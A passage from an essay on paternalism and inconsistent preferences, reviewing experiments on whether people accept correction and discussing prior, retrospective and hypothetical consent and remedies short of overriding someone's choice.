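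Some interveners imposed an option that neither they nor the chooser preferred. Of the 23 who preferred the lottery and knew that the chooser would too, 11 imposed the certain sum. Of the 54 who preferred the certain sum and intervened for someone who would also prefer it, 11 imposed the lottery. Grossmann thinks that some people may regard the safe option as the proper one to impose, whatever they would choose themselves. Perhaps they didn't want to be responsible if the lottery paid nothing.

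Interveners could also tell one chooser the odds, and about four in five did. Some interveners could both inform the chooser and impose an option. In this group, 6 percent of the 236 who informed the chooser also imposed an option, compared with 24 percent of the 54 who didn't inform him. Interveners were about 13 percentage points less likely to share the odds if they expected the chooser's ignorance to lead him to the option they preferred. Grossmann estimates that about 3 percent of interveners kept the chooser uninformed and then used his ignorance as a reason to decide for him.

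These were minor choices made for strangers, and some of the groups were very small. But many of the interveners let their own tastes influence their decisions even though they had no money at stake, knew the odds exactly, and sometimes knew what the chooser wanted. Someone who overrides a relative in ordinary life has to guess at much more and usually cares how things turn out.

### The mother and the flight

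The son who drank two beers thinks his mother's preferences are intransitive, but her earlier reactions to his tiredness and to his cocktail do not form a cycle, because she never said which of those two rides was better.

Suppose he asks her, and she says that the ride after the cocktail was the better of the two. She would then be inconsistent, but this still wouldn't give him what he wants, because she could remove the inconsistency by changing any one of three preferences.

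| What she changes her mind about | Tired driver | Driver who has been drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to ride after a drink | Accepts | Accepts |
| Riding with a tired driver | Refuses | Refuses |
| Which of the two rides is better | Accepts | Refuses |

Under the second and third repairs, she still refuses to get into the car, and under the third she behaves exactly as she did before. The son assumes the first repair because it is the one that gets him to the airport.

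Because he has an interest in the flight, his confidence is poor evidence that he is right about her, though his interest doesn't prove him wrong. Suppose that if she cares only about safety and he is fit to drive, his silence is worth 1 to her because she catches the flight. Suppose also that if she minds being driven by someone who has been drinking, whatever the odds of a crash, the ride is 3 worse for her than missing the flight. By her preferences alone, silence is worthwhile if he is more than 75 percent sure of the first reading. Now suppose catching the flight is also worth 1 to him, and he gives his own preference a weight of 0.43, as Grossmann's interveners did on average when they knew what the chooser wanted. He would then stay silent if he were more than 56 percent sure, and he may not notice that he has lowered the standard.

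He has the same problem as the assistant who didn't know about the bad nights. His model of his mother includes the chance of a crash and how bad it would be to miss a flight. If it leaves out what drinking and driving has meant to her since a relative died, every refusal will look to him like a mistake, and he will be most confident about overriding her where he understands her least. He is also judging his own fitness to drive after drinking, and alcohol can impair that judgement.

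He could check whether he understands what she wants by telling her about the beers and explaining why he thinks the risk is small. If she cares only about safety and his evidence is good, she has a reason to agree. He expects her to refuse anyway. She might be too upset to weigh the evidence, or he might be wrong about what she wants or how safe he is, and he won't learn which if he keeps quiet.

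An intervener who met all four of the original assumptions would have much less reason to hide anything. He might be a sober friend who isn't catching the plane and has reliable evidence that the son can drive safely. He could give her that evidence. If she still refused, he would learn that she cares about something besides the risk, or that she doesn't trust the evidence. He could also give her time to think, because he wouldn't have a plane to catch.

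The son should therefore tell her, even if they miss the flight. He has not shown that she is inconsistent, he doesn't know how she would resolve an inconsistency if she had one, and he wants a particular answer. If his mother isn't flying and he only wants to drop her at her retirement home on the way to the airport, the case for silence is weaker still, because she doesn't gain a flight from it. Whether he is safe to drive is a separate question, which matters to everyone else on the road whatever his mother decides.

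## Do people accept correction, and does their consent settle the matter?

The simplest way to deal with someone's inconsistency is to show it to her and ask whether she wants to correct it. If she does, nobody has to override her. If almost everyone wanted to correct their inconsistencies, an intervener with no time to ask might also claim that the person would have agreed. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested this by showing people their own inconsistent choices and letting them choose again.

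### Arguments for and against consistency

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968), Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives choices that tested whether they followed the conditions behind expected utility theory, then discussed their answers with them. Those who had violated transitivity tended to want to correct themselves. But MacCrimmon guided the discussions, so some executives may have changed their answers because they thought he knew the right ones.

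Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem, in which taking the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second (the Allais pattern) violates independence. People who had violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, and people who had obeyed it read an argument for the Allais pattern. When everyone chose again, the most common response was still to violate independence.

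That experiment was small and used imaginary money. Economists in Osnabrück later repeated it with 147 people and paid them according to their choices. Of the 60 people who chose inconsistently at first, 32 became consistent after reading the argument for consistency. But of the 87 who chose consistently, 33 became inconsistent after reading the argument for the Allais pattern, so the number of inconsistent people rose from 60 to 61. If the economists had tried to persuade only the inconsistent people, more than half of whom changed, they might have concluded that most violations were mistakes.

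Some participants may have gone along with whatever they read, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the argument for consistency persuaded about half of its readers and the argument for the Allais pattern only about a third. In a related experiment, people who read both arguments switched about as often as those who read only the argument against their own choices.

### Adopting a rule and then breaking it

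In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which of six standard rules of rational choice they wanted to follow. The rules included transitivity and independence. For each rule, participants could either have it applied automatically to a choice or make the choice themselves. A participant who adopted transitivity and later chose lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. On average, about 85 percent adopted each rule.

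The participants then chose between lotteries the economists had selected because they often lead people to break the rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant where her choices broke a rule she had adopted. She could change her choices, drop the rule, or leave the conflict as it was.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the reverse of each rule, to find out how often people would adopt a rule just because an experimenter had suggested it. Reversed transitivity, for example, gives C to anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10 percent of participants adopted each reversed rule.

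| What people did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as choices that people themselves regarded as mistakes. But people also changed their choices in 20 percent of the conflicts with reversed rules, which there is almost no reason to follow. Some of the changes in the first column may therefore be due to confusion or a wish to do what the experimenters seemed to want.

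The results for independence were weaker, with people changing their choices to fit it in only 34 percent of conflicts. When Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a simpler version online with 500 people, participants changed their choices in 31 percent of conflicts with independence and 31 percent of conflicts with its reverse. Participants with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If changing one's choices showed that one understood the rule, one would expect the higher scorers to be more inclined to do it, though the economists caution that this is only a correlation.

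Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People corrected violations of a standard rule significantly more often than violations of its reverse for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity, and the other was the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. For some of the remaining rules, there was too little data to show much. People changed their choices in 79 percent of conflicts with the rule that one should always choose the same way between the same two lotteries, but there were only seven conflicts with its reverse to compare.

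Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about A, B and C online with 451 new participants. On average, people who broke the rule after adopting it corrected 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the reversed rule. So people seem to find this rule more compelling than its reverse, but they let about four in five violations stand. About half of them had also adopted the reversed rule, which suggests that many weren't thinking hard about what they were agreeing to.

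### Inconsistent on purpose

The reversed rules may have made the standard ones look better by comparison. Nielsen and Rehbeck also let people revise their choices only if they had adopted the rule they broke, which left out those who had rejected it from the start. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed both parts of the design. They offered 237 people in Bonn four standard rules, which they called "choice assistants", and let everyone reconsider every choice. They also chose lotteries that people might have a reason to rank inconsistently. Their test of transitivity included these three lotteries.

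| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Second lottery | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Third lottery | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out might prefer the second lottery to the first, to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. She might prefer the third to the second, to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9. And she might prefer the first to the third, to avoid getting €9 when she could have had €24. Her preferences form a circle, but she has a reason for each of them.

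Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the rule, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the 240 clear cases were intentional, as were 73 percent of those involving transitivity alone.

The method may overstate how many people meant to be inconsistent. If someone declined a rule at the start, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything, the method would count her inconsistency as intentional, even if she was only tired. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had adopted the rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each of the four rules.

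The two experiments disagree less about transitivity than they seem to. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one lottery was clearly the best, so anyone who ranked the lotteries in a circle had probably made a mistake. People seem more willing to correct an inconsistency when they had no reason for it. An intervener therefore can't assume that the diner wants him to correct her circular preferences just because most people say they want to be transitive. He would have to ask her why she has those preferences.

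### Consent given beforehand

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who adopted a rule agreed in advance to let it determine their choices. In 13 percent of conflicts, they withdrew their agreement once they saw what the rule would have them choose. An intervener who has someone's advance agreement may face a similar change of mind, and would then have to decide whether the agreement still counts.

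The classic case is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens although their song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged to be free. When he begged, they refused. If his earlier order still counted as consent, they did not override him.

Ulysses' order to keep him tied to the mast has a strong claim to be followed. He foresaw that he would beg for release, said what the crew should do about it, and knew that the Sirens' song would be the cause. If he had instead struggled because he could see that the ship was on fire, the crew should have untied him, because his order was not meant for that. Some people with bipolar disorder write similar instructions, asking doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time. A doctor who follows one has to judge whether the patient is refusing for the reason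 the patient foresaw.

Most earlier statements are much weaker than this. They describe a preference, which is evidence of what the person wanted at the time, but they don't give anyone permission to override what the person might want later. Mr. R., the paralysed rider, had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, but he hadn't asked anyone to ignore him if he changed his mind. The car buyer told a friend that she would keep car C if she could have only one, but she didn't authorize her brother to sign for it.

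Even a clear instruction may not settle which self has authority. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she may feel bound to the young man, and that her husband can't release her from a promise she made to someone he no longer resembles.

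The young man would call the change corruption, though his older self might call it growing up. The earlier self can't have authority merely because it came first, or teenagers could bind themselves for life, and the later self can't have it merely because it is speaking now, or the crew should have untied Ulysses. The important questions seem to be whether the change of mind is temporary and whether the person would later disown it. Ulysses wanted to live before he heard the song and would want to live once it was out of earshot. The Russian's new view is settled, so his wife can't say that he consents, though she may still have a promise to keep.

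Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, considers treating a person's conflicting preferences as if they belonged to several selves. Paternalism would then mean deciding how much weight each self should get. He objects that this leaves no person whose autonomy an economist could respect. He holds that preferences may belong to selves, but values belong only to the whole person. The distinction helps with Ulysses, whose wish to live is a lasting value, but less with Joe, the man with the lottery ticket, whose happy and unhappy moods recur and who may not disown either.

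In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings goal the client had set. Of these clients, 202 (28 percent) accepted. Women who were more patient about distant payments than immediate ones in a survey were especially likely to accept, which suggests that some people with this inconsistency know about it and want help. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients offered the account than in a comparison group, even though most of those offered it had declined.

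The 202 clients gave real consent, so the bank could hold them to their commitment. Some of the 508 who refused may not have needed the account, while others may have distrusted it or failed to notice their own weakness. Their refusal alone doesn't show who had which reason. If the bank had locked up everyone's savings because commitment seemed to work, it would have overridden those 508 people without helping the 202, who were willing to sign up anyway.

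### Consent given afterwards

In a 1972 essay, Gerald Dworkin described parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later see that they were wise. Someone who overrides an adult's choices might make the same wager, but he has to act on a prediction that she will consent. If the prediction is wrong, he has overridden her without her consent.

The car buyer's brother may also cause the approval he is hoping for. If he signs for C, the buyer may soon value it more because it is hers, as the students did with their mugs, and tell him he was right. She might have said the same if he had chosen A. Her approval is better evidence for his choice if she would not also have approved of the alternatives.

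People can also be glad of a result and still object to how it came about. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas blinded Dax Cowart and burned most of his body. His doctors treated him for many months, although he repeatedly asked them to let him die. He later became a lawyer and said he was happy to be alive, but he never accepted that the doctors had been right to treat him against his will. His happiness shows that the treatment benefited him, but not that he consented to it, even in retrospect.

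An intervener can learn from later approval how to treat the same person next time. If a man thanks a friend for hiding his car keys when he was drunk, and asks the friend to do it again, the friend has prior consent for the next party. But the man's approval can't give the friend permission for the first party, because the friend didn't yet have it to rely on when hiding the keys.

### Consent that nobody gave

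Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would give under suitable conditions. John Rawls uses it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He thinks they would allow others to act for them, as protection in case they turned out to be unable to look after themselves.

Rawls sets three conditions on this permission. The person's reason or will must have evidently failed. The intervener must be guided by the person's settled aims, as far as he knows them. And the person must be able to accept, once she has recovered, that he did the best thing for her. A patient with a high fever who pulls out his drip might meet all three conditions. The car buyer doesn't meet the first unless every inconsistency counts as an evident failure of reason, and by that standard everyone would meet it, including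 the intervener.

People choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would also have to consider that an intervener may let his own tastes influence him, as many of Grossmann's interveners did, and that they might be the ones he overrides. They could reasonably agree to let others stop them from bleeding to death in a delirium, but not to let others override them just to make their preferences consistent.

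Hédoin suggests that paternalism could be compatible with liberal principles if reasonable people would agree to a general rule that sometimes goes against their preferences. For example, they might recognize that they tend to save too little and support a law that makes everyone contribute to a pension. This argument fits collective decisions better than private ones, because someone acting privately, such as a brother who signs for a car, can't appeal to a rule that nobody has discussed.

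The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. Hypothetical consent is most useful when actual consent is impossible to get. If Lois is about to eat fish contaminated with salmonella, a friend can knock her fork away on the assumption that she would agree, because she has not refused and there is no time to ask. But if he has told her about the salmonella and she still wants the fish, he would have to explain why what she would say under other conditions matters more than what she says now.

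An inconsistent person might agree, if she were thinking clearly, that she ought to be consistent. But there may be several ways for her to become consistent, and her agreement doesn't cover any particular one. If her brother relies on that agreement to sign for option C, he does so without her consent to C.

### Remedies short of override

An intervener can often prevent much of the harm without deciding for the person. He can tell her about the inconsistency, make her wait, give her a way to reverse her choice, or restrain whoever is exploiting her.

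| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves to her | When it is too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out the inconsistency | Losses she would refuse if she noticed them | Every choice, including carrying on | She has to act before she can take it in |
| Delay | Choices she makes in a passing mood | The same choice, later | Waiting does the harm or the chance expires |
| A chance to reverse | Lasting losses from choices she soon regrets | The first choice and the decision to undo it | The result is permanent or she notices too late |
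| Restraining the exploiter | The deals the restraint covers | Everything except those deals | He has already taken her money and gone |

An honest warning interferes least with the diner's choice. If she carries on after hearing it, either she doesn't mind or the warning hasn't convinced her. But the Osnabrück experiment suggests that what people do next depends heavily on which argument they hear. Someone who wants to find out what she thinks, rather than persuade her, should therefore give her the reasons on both sides.

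Delay helps with preferences that change. If Joe had to wait a day before buying his lottery ticket, he might wake up happy and keep his £11. It wouldn't help the diner, who will have the same circular preferences tomorrow. A compulsory delay is also a small override, since it stops people from having what they want when they want it. The mother's flight leaves in two hours, so waiting until her son is completely sober would decide the matter by making them miss it.

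A right to reverse avoids this drawback, because the person immediately gets what she chose. European law, for instance, gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. If Joe could return his ticket for the full £11 instead of selling it for £9, he would no longer lose £2 when his mood changed. The seller would bear the cost and might raise his prices, and he could hardly offer refunds after the draw.

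A right to undo trades protects someone with circular preferences only if it covers the whole series. Suppose the diner has made all three trades and may undo only the last. She would have to give up her mushroom slice to get the onion slice back, and she prefers mushroom to onion, so she won't use the right. If she may undo all three together, she gets back her original slice and her cent, which she prefers to the slice alone.

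Restraining the exploiter works even if the diner never notices the problem. Financial regulators forbid churning, in which brokers make needless trades in a client's account to earn commissions. A similar rule could forbid the waiter to charge for a series of swaps that ends where it began. The diner could still make any one of the swaps, and she would lose only a series that gave her nothing new. A ban on all swaps would also deprive her of the pineapple slice.

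A rule against exploiters can't help someone who loses when nobody is exploiting him. Nobody exploits Professor Procrastinate when he accepts a review he will never write, so his colleagues can only warn him, set an early deadline, or let him withdraw in time for someone to find another reviewer. Even when there is an exploiter, regulators often learn about him from people who have already lost their money.
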